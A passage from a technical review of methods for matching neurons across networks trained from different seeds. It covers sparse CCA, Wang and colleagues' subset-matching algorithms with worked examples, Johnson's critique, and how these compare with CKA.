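Finding the best set of neurons on each side is much harder than in regression. There are about 11 trillion ways to choose four neurons on each side of conv1. *A Simple and Provable Algorithm for Sparse Diagonal CCA* (Asteris, Kyrillidis and colleagues, 2016) shows that the problem is NP-hard even in a simplified form, so no known algorithm can solve large cases reliably in reasonable time. *On Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Li, Dey and Xie, 2024) presents an exact solver that took between 37 minutes and an hour with 20 variables per side and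 ran out of time with 40. Greedy search took about a second and found the optimum in every case that the exact solver finished. With 100 variables per side, it came within 0.23% of an upper bound on the optimum. But the data were synthetic and contained a single planted relationship, which is probably easier to find than overlapping groups of neurons.

The simplified form treats the variables on each side as uncorrelated, a common assumption when there are few samples. With neurons, this would favour groups of duplicates. If one network has k copies of a neuron and the other has l, the simplified objective reaches √(kl), while a rotated group with no copies reaches only 1. The full objective gives both groups a correlation of 1.

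### What one pair of weight vectors shows

Each sparse CCA solution gives one weighted sum per network, and so one shared direction. In the merged case, where a = b1 + b2, the canonical correlation is 1 even though a explains only half the variance of b1. A high canonical correlation therefore doesn't mean that the selected neurons span the same subspace.

A rotated pair needs two solutions. The first might match a sum of both A neurons to b1, and the second their difference to b2. The union of the selected neurons is the whole group. To find further pairs of weighted sums, one can subtract the part of the correlations between the two sets that the last pair accounts for and run the method again, as *Relating drug–protein interaction network with drug side effects* does for proteins and side effects. Someone then has to decide which pairs belong to the same group.

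Sparse CCA could also group unrelated neurons. If four neurons in A each have a near-perfect match in B, the sum of the four in A correlates just as well with the sum of their matches in B. Sparse CCA could then return all eight as one group, although they are four separate one-to-one matches. A correlation near 1 is therefore interesting only if no smaller subset of those neurons reaches it.

Wiesel and colleagues note that ordinary CCA finds a correlation of 1, whatever the data, when there are fewer samples than variables in the two sets combined. Two layers of 384 neurons each would need more than 768 samples to avoid this, and many more for a reliable result.

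### CCA between artificial networks

No published study seems to use sparse CCA to match the neurons of networks trained from different seeds. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the CCA measures that researchers have applied to neural networks, all of which are dense. The best known is *SVCCA* (2017), which removes low-variance directions from each layer before applying CCA. It can show that two layers share a subspace, but not which neurons are responsible.

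*Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) uses dense CCA to match individual neurons. Uriot and Izzo objected that the 2015 L1 fit ignores overlap among the predicted neurons and requires a separate model for each one. The first objection is fair, but the second is mistaken, because one mapping layer predicts all the neurons together. Their method takes the neurons with the largest weights of the same sign from each canonical pair, so it also produces one-to-one matches.

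Uriot and Izzo tested the matches by reordering the neurons of one network and averaging its weights with those of another, using 200 pairs of small networks for each of two image datasets. Matching by correlation worked much better than CCA on handwritten digits, but CCA did better on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. The original CIFAR-10 networks were about 40% accurate, and the averaged networks were 25% accurate after CCA matching but only 10%, the level of guessing, without matching. Uriot and Izzo suggest that neurons correspond in a more many-to-many way on harder data. The result fits that idea, but the experiment hardly tests it, because their method keeps only one neuron from each network for each canonical pair.

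*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar et al., 2026) contains the closest use of sparse CCA. It compares separately trained models of wearable-sensor data, including one for pulse signals and one for motion, that each produce 256 numbers per person. An L1 penalty of up to 0.02 preserved more than 95% of dense CCA's alignment, while penalties above 0.04 reduced it substantially. Sparse weights on both sides can therefore relate independently trained networks. But the models differed in their input and sometimes their architecture, and the method selected components from a prior decomposition of the 256 numbers instead of individual neurons.

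## Finding neuron subsets that span the same subspace

The groupings so far come from clustering weights or correlations, without first defining a matched group. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines a group of neurons in network A as matching a group in network B if the two groups span the same subspace, or nearly the same one. The only setting is a tolerance, ε, with no penalty to tune or number of clusters to choose.

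Spans matter because each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a ReLU. If a subset X of A's neurons has the same span as a subset Y of B's, then for any weights on X, some weights on Y give the same sum on every input. The next layer can therefore get the same information from either subset, even if no neuron in X resembles any neuron in Y.

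The definition is slightly stricter than this argument requires. The next layer's bias could cancel a constant shift in a neuron's activations, but such a shift can change the subspace that the neurons span. For example, the activation vectors (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2) differ only by a constant, but they span different subspaces because neither is a multiple of the other. Subtracting each neuron's mean activation first would remove the effect of these shifts.

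### What the tolerance means

Two trained networks will hardly ever have groups with exactly the same span. Wang and colleagues therefore call (X, Y) an ε-approximate match, for ε from 0 up to but not including 1, if

$$\operatorname{dist}(z_x, \operatorname{span}(Y)) \le \varepsilon \lVert z_x\rVert \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

$$\operatorname{dist}(z_y, \operatorname{span}(X)) \le \varepsilon \lVert z_y\rVert \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } Y.$$

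Here $z_x$ is the activation vector of neuron x, and dist is the distance from that vector to the nearest point of the span. At ε = 0 the match is exact and the two spans are equal.

The nearest point is the least-squares prediction of the neuron from the other group. Its error is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the prediction and the error add up to that of $z_x$. In a regression without an intercept, according to SAS's *Analysis of Variance*, a page of documentation for statistics software, R² compares the squared error with the target's squared length, not with its squared deviation from the mean. Each neuron in a match therefore has

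$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{dist}^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2} \ge 1 - \varepsilon^2.$$

| ε | Lowest R² allowed | Largest angle between neuron and span |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 17° |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 45° |

In the published NIPS reviews of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), one reviewer asked how to interpret the size of ε. Converting ε to R² is probably the most useful way to do this, and it shows that values of ε that sound lenient are demanding. For example, the dense conv1 fit of Li and colleagues reached an average R² of about 0.66, which corresponds to an ε of 0.58.

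That comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues centred their neurons and this R² is uncentred. Uncentred R² can be higher than centred R², because activations are never negative after a ReLU and a neuron's mean may account for much of its squared length. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, a constant prediction gives an uncentred R² of 0.8 while explaining none of the variation. Uncentred R² can also be lower. For example, predicting (1, 1, 2) from (0, 0, 1) gives an uncentred R² of only 0.67, although the centred R² is 1.

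Every neuron has to pass the test separately, so a few well-predicted neurons with large variance cannot make up for badly predicted ones, as they can in a pooled R².

### The maximum match

Suppose (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) are both matches at the same ε. Each neuron in X₁ is close enough to the span of Y₁. Adding the neurons of Y₂ cannot shrink that span, so the neuron cannot end up further from it. The same argument applies to the neurons in X₂, Y₁ and Y₂, so the combined pair (X₁ ∪ X₂, Y₁ ∪ Y₂) is also a match.

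It follows that the union of all the matches between two layers is itself a match. This is the maximum match. It is unique for a given ε, though it may be empty. Wang and colleagues use its size as a similarity score,

$$s(\varepsilon) = \frac{|X^*| + |Y^*|}{|\mathcal{X}| + |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where X* and Y* are the two sides of the maximum match and the denominator counts all the neurons in both layers. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, disputes that it measures similarity at all.

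An invertible linear transformation of a layer's neurons preserves the subspace that the whole layer spans, but not necessarily the subspaces that subsets of its neurons span. The score can therefore change under such a transformation, although Klabunde and colleagues say that it cannot, on the grounds that the subspaces stay the same. Suppose A has one neuron each for the uncorrelated features f1 and f2, and B has one each for f1 and f3. The two f1 neurons match, so the score is 0.5. If B's neurons are rotated by 45°, to (f1 + f3)/√2 and (f1 − f3)/√2, the layer still spans the same plane, but the score is 0 at any ε below 0.71. This dependence on the axes is desirable in a method meant to compare neurons.

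To find the maximum match by trying every pair of subsets would be hopeless. Two layers of 64 neurons have 2¹²⁸ such pairs. Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 instead starts with everything and deletes:

1. Start with all the neurons of both layers.
2. Predict each remaining neuron of A from all the remaining neurons of B, and delete those whose relative distance (the distance divided by the neuron's length) is above ε.
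3. Do the same for the neurons of B, using the remaining neurons of A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round deletes nothing.

The algorithm deletes a neuron only when all the remaining neurons on the other side together cannot express it. No subset of them can express it either, so the neuron belongs to no match among the remaining neurons, and deleting it leaves the maximum match intact. When the deletions stop, the remaining neurons satisfy both conditions and so form a match. This match contains the maximum match, so the two must be the same.

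The running time is polynomial. Every round except the last deletes at least one neuron, so two layers of 384 neurons need at most 769 rounds, each with at most 768 least-squares predictions.

Reimplementations should follow the steps above rather than the paper's pseudocode, which differs in two ways. First, both the pseudocode and the paper's description of the algorithm in words compare the distance with ε instead of ε‖z‖, which is equivalent only if every activation vector has length 1. Second, the pseudocode skips step 3 whenever step 2 has deleted nothing. In the merged case from earlier, A has the single neuron f1 + f2 and B has f1 and f2. Step 2 deletes nothing, because f1 and f2 reproduce their sum, so the pseudocode stops and reports a complete match at any tolerance. With the networks swapped, it reports no match for any ε below 0.71.

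### Simple matches

The maximum match may contain hundreds of neurons, and its size doesn't show which of them belong together. Wang and colleagues define a simple match as a non-empty match that is not a union of smaller matches. The networks agree at the level of single neurons if most simple matches pair one neuron with one neuron, but only at the level of big groups if all simple matches are large.

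Their decomposition theorem states that every match is a union of simple matches. This follows because a match that is not simple is, by definition, a union of smaller matches. Any of those that are not simple can be split in the same way, and the process must end because the pieces keep shrinking.

Suppose the activation vectors within each network are linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's vector is an exact weighted sum of the others in its layer. Then the neurons common to two exact matches, (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂), also form an exact match. If a neuron x belongs to both X₁ and X₂, its activation vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in Y₁ and also of those in Y₂. Because B's vectors are linearly independent, these two sums must have the same weights, so only neurons in both Y₁ and Y₂ can have nonzero weights.

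Each neuron in the maximum match therefore has a single smallest match, the intersection of all the matches that contain it. Wang and colleagues prove that these smallest matches are exactly the simple matches, so there are at most as many simple matches as neurons.

### Finding the smallest match around a neuron

Algorithm 2 finds the smallest match for a chosen neuron. It begins with the maximum match and tries removing each neuron in turn. After each removal, it runs Algorithm 1 on the remaining neurons. If the result still contains the chosen neuron, that result becomes the current match. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the removed neuron.

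An example from the paper's appendix is small enough to run by hand. There are two inputs and two neurons per network:

$$x_1 = y_1 = (1,0), \quad x_2 = (0,1), \quad y_2 = (1,1).$$

Network A has a neuron for each of two features. Network B has one neuron for the first feature and one that combines both. Any ε below 0.71 gives the same results.

Algorithm 1 deletes no neurons because x1 equals y1, x2 equals y2 − y1, and y2 equals x1 + x2. The maximum match is therefore all of both layers.

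Next, we run Algorithm 2 to find the smallest match containing x1. It removes x2, so y1 and y2 must both be expressed using x1 alone. x1 reproduces y1, but y2 has a relative distance of 0.71 from x1, so Algorithm 1 deletes y2. The result, ({x1}, {y1}), still contains x1, so it becomes the current match. Algorithm 2 then tries removing y1, but this leaves nothing to express x1, so it restores y1. The smallest match for x1 is therefore ({x1}, {y1}), which is also the smallest match for y1.

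For x2, every removal fails:

| Neuron removed | What Algorithm 1 then deletes (relative distance) | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | y1 (1) and y2 (0.71), then x2 | nothing |
| y1 | x1 (0.71) and x2 (0.71), then y2 | nothing |
| y2 | x2 (1) | ({x1}, {y1}) |

The smallest match for either x2 or y2 is therefore both entire layers. The example has two simple matches, one inside the other. Removing the smaller from the larger leaves x2 and y2, which do not match because x2 equals y2 only after y1 is subtracted. Adding the sizes of the simple matches would count x1 and y1 twice.

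Algorithm 2 needs to test each neuron only once, because if removing a neuron leaves the chosen neuron unmatched, removing it later from a smaller set will too. One run therefore calls Algorithm 1 at most once per neuron, plus once at the start. Finding all the exact simple matches between two layers of 384 neurons takes one run for each of the 768 neurons, or up to about 590,000 calls.

The skipped check in the printed pseudocode also causes a problem here. Once both x1 and x2 have been removed, step 2 has no neuron of A left to delete, so step 3 never runs. Algorithm 2 then returns a "match" for y1 that contains no neuron of A.

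### When a neuron has many smallest matches

The guarantee of one smallest match per neuron depends on linear independence. Suppose each network has three neurons evaluated on two inputs, with x1 = (0, 1), y1 = (1, 0), x2 = y2 = (1, 1) and x3 = y3 = (1, −1). Both ({x1, x2}, {y1, y2}) and ({x1, x3}, {y1, y3}) are exact matches, but they share only x1 and y1, which are at right angles and so do not match each other. The neuron x1 therefore has at least two different minimal matches (matches that contain x1 but no smaller match containing x1), and the full match can be decomposed in more than one way. Wang and colleagues construct examples of this kind in which the number of simple matches grows faster than any fixed power of the number of neurons.

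With a tolerance above zero, the number of simple matches can be exponential even when all the neurons within each network are at right angles to each other. Another construction in the paper has n neurons per network, where n is a power of 2, and works for any ε below 1/3. For n = 32 and ε = 0.3, each neuron of A has a partner in B that predicts it with an R² of 0.83, and each of the other 31 neurons in B adds 0.0056. Any 16 of the 32 pairs are enough to reach the required R² of 0.91, and fewer are not, so each of the roughly 601 million ways to choose 16 pairs gives a simple match.

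This construction is artificial, but it shows that the size of simple matches is easy to misread. Each neuron in one network nearly matches a neuron in the other, yet every simple match has at least 16 neurons on each side. At ε = 0.42, the same layers would split into 32 one-to-one matches. A simple match can therefore be large just because individual counterparts narrowly miss the tolerance.

For approximate matches, Algorithm 2 returns one of the minimal matches for the chosen neuron, and which one depends on the order in which it removes neurons. Algorithm 3 finds the rest. A new minimal match cannot contain any of those already found, so it must lack at least one neuron from each. Algorithm 3 therefore tries every way of picking one neuron from each known match, deletes the picked neurons from both layers and runs Algorithm 2 on the remaining neurons.

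The algorithm that finds all minimal matches for a neuron runs in time $L^{O(N_v)}$, where L is the size of the input (the number of neurons times the number of activations recorded for each) and $N_v$ is the number of minimal matches. Once it has found ten matches of 20 neurons each, there are 20¹⁰ ways to pick one neuron from each match, or about ten trillion. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues instead ran a randomized version of Algorithm 2 several times for every neuron and collected the different matches it returned. This is practical but may miss some matches.

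They also prove that the full search is polynomial under two conditions:

- Within each network, the spans of any two non-overlapping groups of neurons are at least an angle θ apart.
- No neuron has a relative distance between ε and λε from the span of any set of neurons in the other network, where λ = 1 + 2/sin θ.

The value of λ comes from the same intersection argument as before. If x belongs to two matches, the predictions from Y₁ and Y₂ are each within ε of x, relative to its length, so they differ by at most 2ε. The first condition then limits the contribution of the neurons in Y₁ but not in Y₂ to 2ε/sin θ. Without that contribution, the neurons in both Y₁ and Y₂ still predict x to within ε + 2ε/sin θ, which is λε. By the second condition, the distance from x to the span of these shared neurons is then at most ε. The intersection of two matches is therefore also a match, so no neuron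 has more than one minimal match.

Trained layers are unlikely to satisfy these conditions. If all the neurons in a network are at right angles, λ is 3, so at ε = 0.1 no set of neurons may predict another network's neuron with an R² between 0.91 and 0.99. A single pair of neurons with a cosine of 0.87 reduces θ to 30° or less, which raises λ to at least 5 and widens the forbidden range to at least 0.75 to 0.99. As predictors are removed one at a time, R² would have to cross that range in a single step, for every neuron and in every order of removal. The conditions also rule out any ε of 1/3 or more, because a neuron's relative distance from the empty set is 1, which falls in the forbidden range once λε reaches 1.

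### Why split features do not match

Requiring each side to express the other greatly changes which of the earlier cases count as matches. The table shows the results for any ε below 0.71, using the same made-up features as before.

| Case | Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Maximum match | Simple matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | f1, f2 | f1, f2 | all four | two one-to-one |
| Merged in A, split in B | f1 + f2 | f1, f2 | none | none |
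| Rotated | (f1 + f2)/√2, (f1 − f2)/√2 | f1, f2 | all four | one two-to-two |
| Duplicated in B | f1 | f1, f1 | all three | two one-to-one |
| Missing | f1 | f2 | none | none |

Subset matching finds the rotated pair even at ε = 0, because the two groups span the same plane. It also distinguishes slight rotations from larger ones. At ε = 0.3, two neurons that have turned by less than 17° count as one-to-one matches.

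Algorithm 1 gives the same result for the split feature as for the missing one. In the first round, it keeps the merged neuron, since f1 and f2 reproduce it exactly, but deletes f1 and f2, since the merged neuron cannot reproduce either of them. In the next round, it deletes the merged neuron too, because no remaining neurons can express it. It deletes the face neurons in the four-picture example in the same way.

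If the neurons' vectors in each network are linearly independent, the span of a group of neurons has as many dimensions as the group has neurons. Two groups with exactly the same span must therefore have the same number of neurons, so one neuron can never exactly match two.

Raising the tolerance does not really help. A neuron that merges k uncorrelated features equally has a relative distance of √(1 − 1/k) from each of them, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four. At such tolerances, a neuron would also match many neurons it has little to do with. The split would still not appear as a group, because the angle between two neurons is the same in both directions. If one neuron can express each of k others to within ε, each of the k can also express it. The match then breaks up into k one-to-one matches, so a one-to-two simple match cannot exist at any ε.

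When features usually occur together, a smaller tolerance is enough for one-to-one matches. If f1 and f2 have a correlation of 0.8, their sum has a relative distance of 0.32 from each. At ε = 0.35, the split would count as two one-to-one matches that share the merged neuron, just as an exact duplicate would.

When ε is above zero, large groups can match even if one has a neuron fewer than the other, but small groups may not. Suppose A has 16 neurons, and B has 15 of the 16 neurons produced by a rotation that mixes A's neurons with weights of equal magnitude. Each neuron in A then has a relative distance of 1/√16, or 0.25, from the subspace spanned by B's neurons, so all 31 neurons match at ε = 0.3. If A has four neurons and B similarly has three, the distance is 0.5 and all seven are deleted at the same ε, even though the networks share three of the four dimensions.

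Two networks can still match when a neuron merges features. In the example we ran by hand, y2 merges two features, but B also has y1 for one of them and can recover the other by subtraction. A match depends on whether each network has enough neurons to span everything the other network's neurons carry.

A neuron that never responds to any input has a zero activation vector, which lies in the span of the empty set. Under the definition, it therefore matches even without a counterpart in the other network. Removing such neurons before the comparison keeps them from raising the score.

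The reviewer who asked about ε in the NIPS reviews also raised the case of two layers that share a single direction spread over all their neurons. For example, let A have the neurons f1 and f2, and let B have (f1 + f2)/2 + f3 and (f1 + f2)/2 − f3. In both networks, the two neurons add up to f1 + f2, so the next layer can compute the same quantity from either one. CCA would find this shared sum with a correlation of 1. But A's neurons are at a relative distance of 0.71 from the plane spanned by B's, and B's are at 0.82 from the plane spanned by A's, so the maximum match is empty at any lower tolerance.

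For splits, the first round of Algorithm 1 can provide the missing information before it deletes any neurons, by measuring every neuron's distance from the whole of the other layer. In the merged case, this distance is 0 for the merged neuron and 0.71 for each of its parts, the same asymmetry as in the two-direction test. Reporting these distances alongside the maximum match can distinguish split features from missing ones, whose distances are close to 1 on both sides.

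## What subset matching found, and the dispute over it

Wang and colleagues applied subset matching to image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and found almost no matching neurons in most convolutional layers. They called this surprising, because researchers generally expected such layers to learn the same patterns. They left open whether the networks learn different representations or subset matching measures similarity poorly.

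### The measurements

Wang and colleagues tested two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained five networks and averaged the similarity score (matched neurons divided by all neurons) over the ten possible pairs. Accuracies, almost certainly on CIFAR-10, ranged from 91.10% for VGG11 to 95.33% for ResNet34. They also compared VGG16 networks trained on ImageNet, but described the accuracy of those networks only as relatively low. The published reviews of their paper suggest that the submitted version covered only VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and the reviewers wanted more experiments.

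The team recorded activations after the ReLU on the validation images. A convolutional neuron produces one value per position in each image, so they drew random samples of these values, each with as many values as there were images, and averaged the scores. They measured each neuron's distance on the same values they had used to predict it, which can only raise the score. The effect should be small, since 512 unrelated neurons would explain only about 5% of the variance across 10,000 images by chance.

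Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Scores were higher near the input and sometimes near the output. The ten pairs gave similar values, so the pattern did not depend on an unusual seed, but it did depend on ε. The lower layers became highly similar only at ε = 0.5, and one NIPS reviewer questioned the conclusion that they therefore differ. At that tolerance, the other network still has to explain 75% of each neuron, so these layers had a lot in common.

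The higher scores near the input are weak evidence that the two networks learned similar representations. Wang and colleagues point out that early filters have few parameters, which confines the neurons to a low-dimensional space. In the first layer of a standard VGG network, each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so before the ReLU a neuron is a weighted sum of 27 pixel values plus a constant. The layer's 64 neurons therefore span at most 28 dimensions. Almost any set of 64 random filters spans all 28, so two untrained first layers would match completely at ε = 0.

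Wang and colleagues compared untrained networks, a baseline that a reviewer had suggested. Two untrained networks matched to some extent, while an untrained network and a trained one matched much less. The team attributes this to the random weights of both untrained networks coming from the same distribution. Some matching therefore occurs without training, so a moderate score between trained networks means little without this baseline.

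### How large the simple matches were

Wang and colleagues looked for simple matches in one layer near the input, at ε = 0.3, and one near the output, at ε = 0.152, to see which neurons belonged together. The maximum match contained 44 of one network's neurons in the layer near the input and 118 in the layer near the output. Small simple matches were rare in both layers, and the plotted sizes near the output range from about 85 to 110. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation, even in these layers.

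A large simple match is poor evidence for that conclusion, because a neuron may have a single counterpart that only just misses the tolerance. At ε = 0.152, R² has to reach 0.977. Suppose every neuron in both layers carries the same signal, plus activity of its own that makes up 2.28% of its variance. Any two neurons then correlate at 0.977, but one predicts another with an R² of only 0.955. Adding more predictors averages out their separate activity, and it takes 75 of them to reach the required R². Every simple match would therefore have 75 neurons on each side, even though any two neurons are almost interchangeable.

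The team did find a few small simple matches in two fully connected layers. For each neuron in these matches, they showed the nine images that activated it most. The reviewer who had asked for the untrained baseline found these images compelling.

### What the ReLU can hide

Low scores in the middle layers may also come partly from measuring after the ReLU. Thobani and colleagues found that a nonlinearity can considerably weaken linear fits in these layers.

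Subset matching is very sensitive to this. In the rotated pair from earlier, with normally distributed features, the two neurons in each network match the other two exactly before the ReLU. Afterwards, the relative distance from the other network's span is 0.37 for one neuron in each network and 0.62 for the other. At ε = 0.5, Algorithm 1 deletes the neuron in network A with the larger distance. With only one neuron left to predict them, B's neurons are then at distances of at least 0.66, so the algorithm deletes them too, and then the last neuron of A. The maximum match is empty at any ε below 0.62. In a larger group, additional neurons might make up for some of the loss, so it would be worth rerunning the comparison on activations from before the ReLU.

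### Johnson's objection

In early 2019, Johnson argued that subset matching is unlikely to measure similarity accurately, because two networks can give identical outputs without any match in a hidden layer. The unmatched layers can also span isomorphic subspaces, in which case Johnson thinks we should regard them as the same.

The example offered in support has two inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two small networks without biases. Network A passes both coordinates to its hidden ReLU neurons unchanged, while network B first reverses the sign of the second coordinate. In both networks, each of the two output neurons subtracts the second hidden neuron from the first. Working through the printed weights gives these activation vectors:

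| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden neuron 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Each output neuron | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

This example differs from the one Johnson describes. The networks' outputs are different, and their first hidden neurons are identical. Both of A's hidden neurons match B's first hidden neuron, so the maximum match contains three of the four neurons and the score is 0.75, not 0. The hidden layers also do not span isomorphic subspaces, since A's neurons span a line and B's span a plane.

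Even a corrected example would not support the second argument. Two finite-dimensional subspaces are isomorphic whenever they have the same dimension. A neuron that detects wheels and a neuron that detects faces each span a line, and any two lines are isomorphic. By this standard, any two layers of 64 linearly independent neurons would have the same representation, even if one network was untrained. Subset matching is a much stricter test, because the two groups of neurons have to span the same subspace over the same inputs.

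### The same output without a match

Johnson's first argument is correct, however, and a different example shows why. Let both networks process three inputs:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (network A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 (network A) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y1 (network B) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y2 (network B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: x1 + x2, or y1 − y2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks can produce the output (1, 1, 0) from their hidden neurons. But x1 and x2 each have a relative distance of 0.71 from the span of B's neurons, because each of B's neurons responds identically to the first two inputs. When ε is below 0.71, Algorithm 1 deletes x1 and x2 immediately, leaving nothing to match y1 and y2. At ε = 0.75, it keeps x1 and x2 at first but deletes y2, which is orthogonal to both. With only y1 left in B, the distance of x1 and x2 rises to 0.82, so the algorithm deletes them too.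 The maximum match is empty at every ε below 0.82.

The NIPS reviewer had raised this kind of case before Johnson did. The hidden layers share one direction, (1, 1, 0), but neither network has a group of neurons that spans only that direction. Subtracting the means does not produce a match, because neuron y1 is constant and drops out, and y2 explains only a quarter of the variance of x1 or x2.

A score of zero therefore does not show that two networks compute different outputs, or that their outputs depend on different information. But Johnson goes too far in concluding that the comparison may well be uninformative. The hidden layers do differ, because network A's distinguishes the first two inputs and network B's does not. An empty match correctly shows that neither network's neurons can replace the other's.

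The example also undermines part of Wang and colleagues' explanation for the higher scores near the output. They argued that two accurate networks must have similar outputs, and that the layers just before the output must therefore be similar too. But with ten classes, similar outputs require only that ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations agree. If two layers of 512 neurons shared only ten directions, all directions had equal variance, and the shared ones were spread evenly over the neurons, predicting any one neuron from the other network would give an R² of about 0.02. Neurons near the output would match only if something else were also true, for example that most of the layer's variance lies in the directions that separate the classes.

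Csiszárik and colleagues found that a single linear map plus a constant can join such networks and still give high accuracy. This would be hard to explain if a low subset score meant that the networks had little usable information in common.

### Why the L1 fits looked better

Li and colleagues had concluded from their L1 fits that neurons in the first two layers of AlexNet often correspond individually or in small groups. Wang and colleagues found almost no small groups. The two teams studied different networks, but their methods can also disagree about the same pair of layers. The table shows four made-up pairs, with independent features of equal variance.

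| Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Average R², A from B | Average R², B from A | Subset score at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, f2, f3 | f1, f2, f4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| f1, f2, f3 | noisy copies, each correlating with its original at 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| f1 + f2 | f1, f2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| f1 to f11 | f1 + f2, f2 + f3, and so on to f11 + f12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average R², but only the first has any matches. In the first pair, two neurons in each network have exact counterparts and the third has none. In the second, every neuron has a fairly good counterpart, but its R² of 0.67 is below the 0.91 that ε = 0.3 requires. The dense conv1 fit of Li and colleagues had an average R² of about 0.66, which could come from either situation, so its subset score could be substantial or zero.

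The third pair is the familiar split, which subset matching rejects. Li and colleagues fitted only one direction, so if Net2 is the network with the merged neuron, their fit is perfect and uses just two inputs. A layer made entirely of such splits would look like ideal evidence for sparse correspondence in their analysis and like a complete mismatch under subset matching.

In the last pair, each of B's 11 neurons adds two neighbouring features, and A lacks only f12. Each of A's neurons has a relative distance of 0.289 from the span of B's neurons, just within the tolerance. Ten of B's neurons are exact sums of A's neurons, but the eleventh, f11 + f12, has a distance of 0.71 from the span of A's neurons, so Algorithm 1 deletes it. The distance for each of A's neurons then rises to 0.302, just over the tolerance, so the algorithm deletes all of them and then the rest of B's, which leaves a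 score of zero. With a tolerance of ε = 0.31, the same layers would score 0.95.

A score near zero may therefore mean that the networks have almost nothing in common, that most neurons have moderately good counterparts, or that deleting a few neurons pushed the others past the tolerance. Plotting the score for several values of ε, as Wang and colleagues did, helps to detect the last case but does not distinguish splits from missing features.

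Both studies found little correspondence in deeper layers, but the comparison with single partners showed that the high errors of the 2015 mapping layers came at least partly from unfinished training. Subset matching with exact least squares avoids that problem, so its low scores are better evidence that few neurons in these layers have close linear counterparts after the ReLU.

### High similarity by another measure

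In 2019, a new measure made networks trained from different seeds look much more alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing layers. CKA measures how far two layers agree on which inputs are similar to each other. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F},$$

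where the columns of A and B are the centred activation vectors, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances (times a constant) between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with the CCA measures. They described subset matching and its small matches in intermediate layers, but left it out of this test. They also wrote that they knew of no earlier use of linear regression to measure the similarity of networks, although the mapping layer of Li and colleagues was one.

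Two layers can easily have high CKA and an empty maximum match, because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons each share a single direction, which accounts for half of every neuron's variance. The rest of each layer's variance is divided equally among 99 directions that are unrelated between the networks. CKA is then 0.99, but each layer explains only half of the variance of each neuron in the other, so no neurons match at any ε below 0.71.

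Real layers seem to have some of this structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks agreed mainly on the directions with the largest variance, which were far fewer than the neurons in the layer. The last layer before the output had 64 neurons, but the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) confirmed the weakness of CKA by deleting a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. CKA was insensitive to the loss of all but the largest.

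The layer-identification test therefore does not settle the dispute. A measure scores well on it by matching layers at the same depth in different networks, and a few strong shared directions may be enough for that. Wang and colleagues asked whether particular neurons can replace each other, which also depends on the weaker directions.

### Little use since

Subset matching appears in surveys but is hardly used in practice. Klabunde and colleagues include it in their survey under the name "maximum matching similarity". The journal version, Klabunde (2025), repeats their mistaken claim that invertible linear transformations leave the score unchanged. This claim wrongly groups subset matching with CCA, which ignores how a layer divides information among its neurons.

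Subset matching does share one known weakness of that class, though. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between layers that have as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs. Subset matching cannot distinguish between them either, because each layer's neurons then span every possible activation vector and the score is always 1. Comparisons of wide layers therefore need many more inputs than neurons.

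*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs 24 similarity measures through six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. It includes linear regression and both kinds of correlation matching from the 2015 AlexNet study, but not subset matching, so subset matching's performance on these tests is unknown.

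Recent searches for shared neurons in large models have returned to matching neurons in pairs. The mutual-best-match rule of Dravid and colleagues has a looser version, in which each neuron only has to be among the other's k most similar counterparts. A neuron can then belong to several pairs, but the two neurons in each pair still have to be similar to each other.

Wang and colleagues released their code, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of their experiments since 2020, or used subset matching on newer networks such as large language models.

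## Testing whether a sparse map preserves what the network uses

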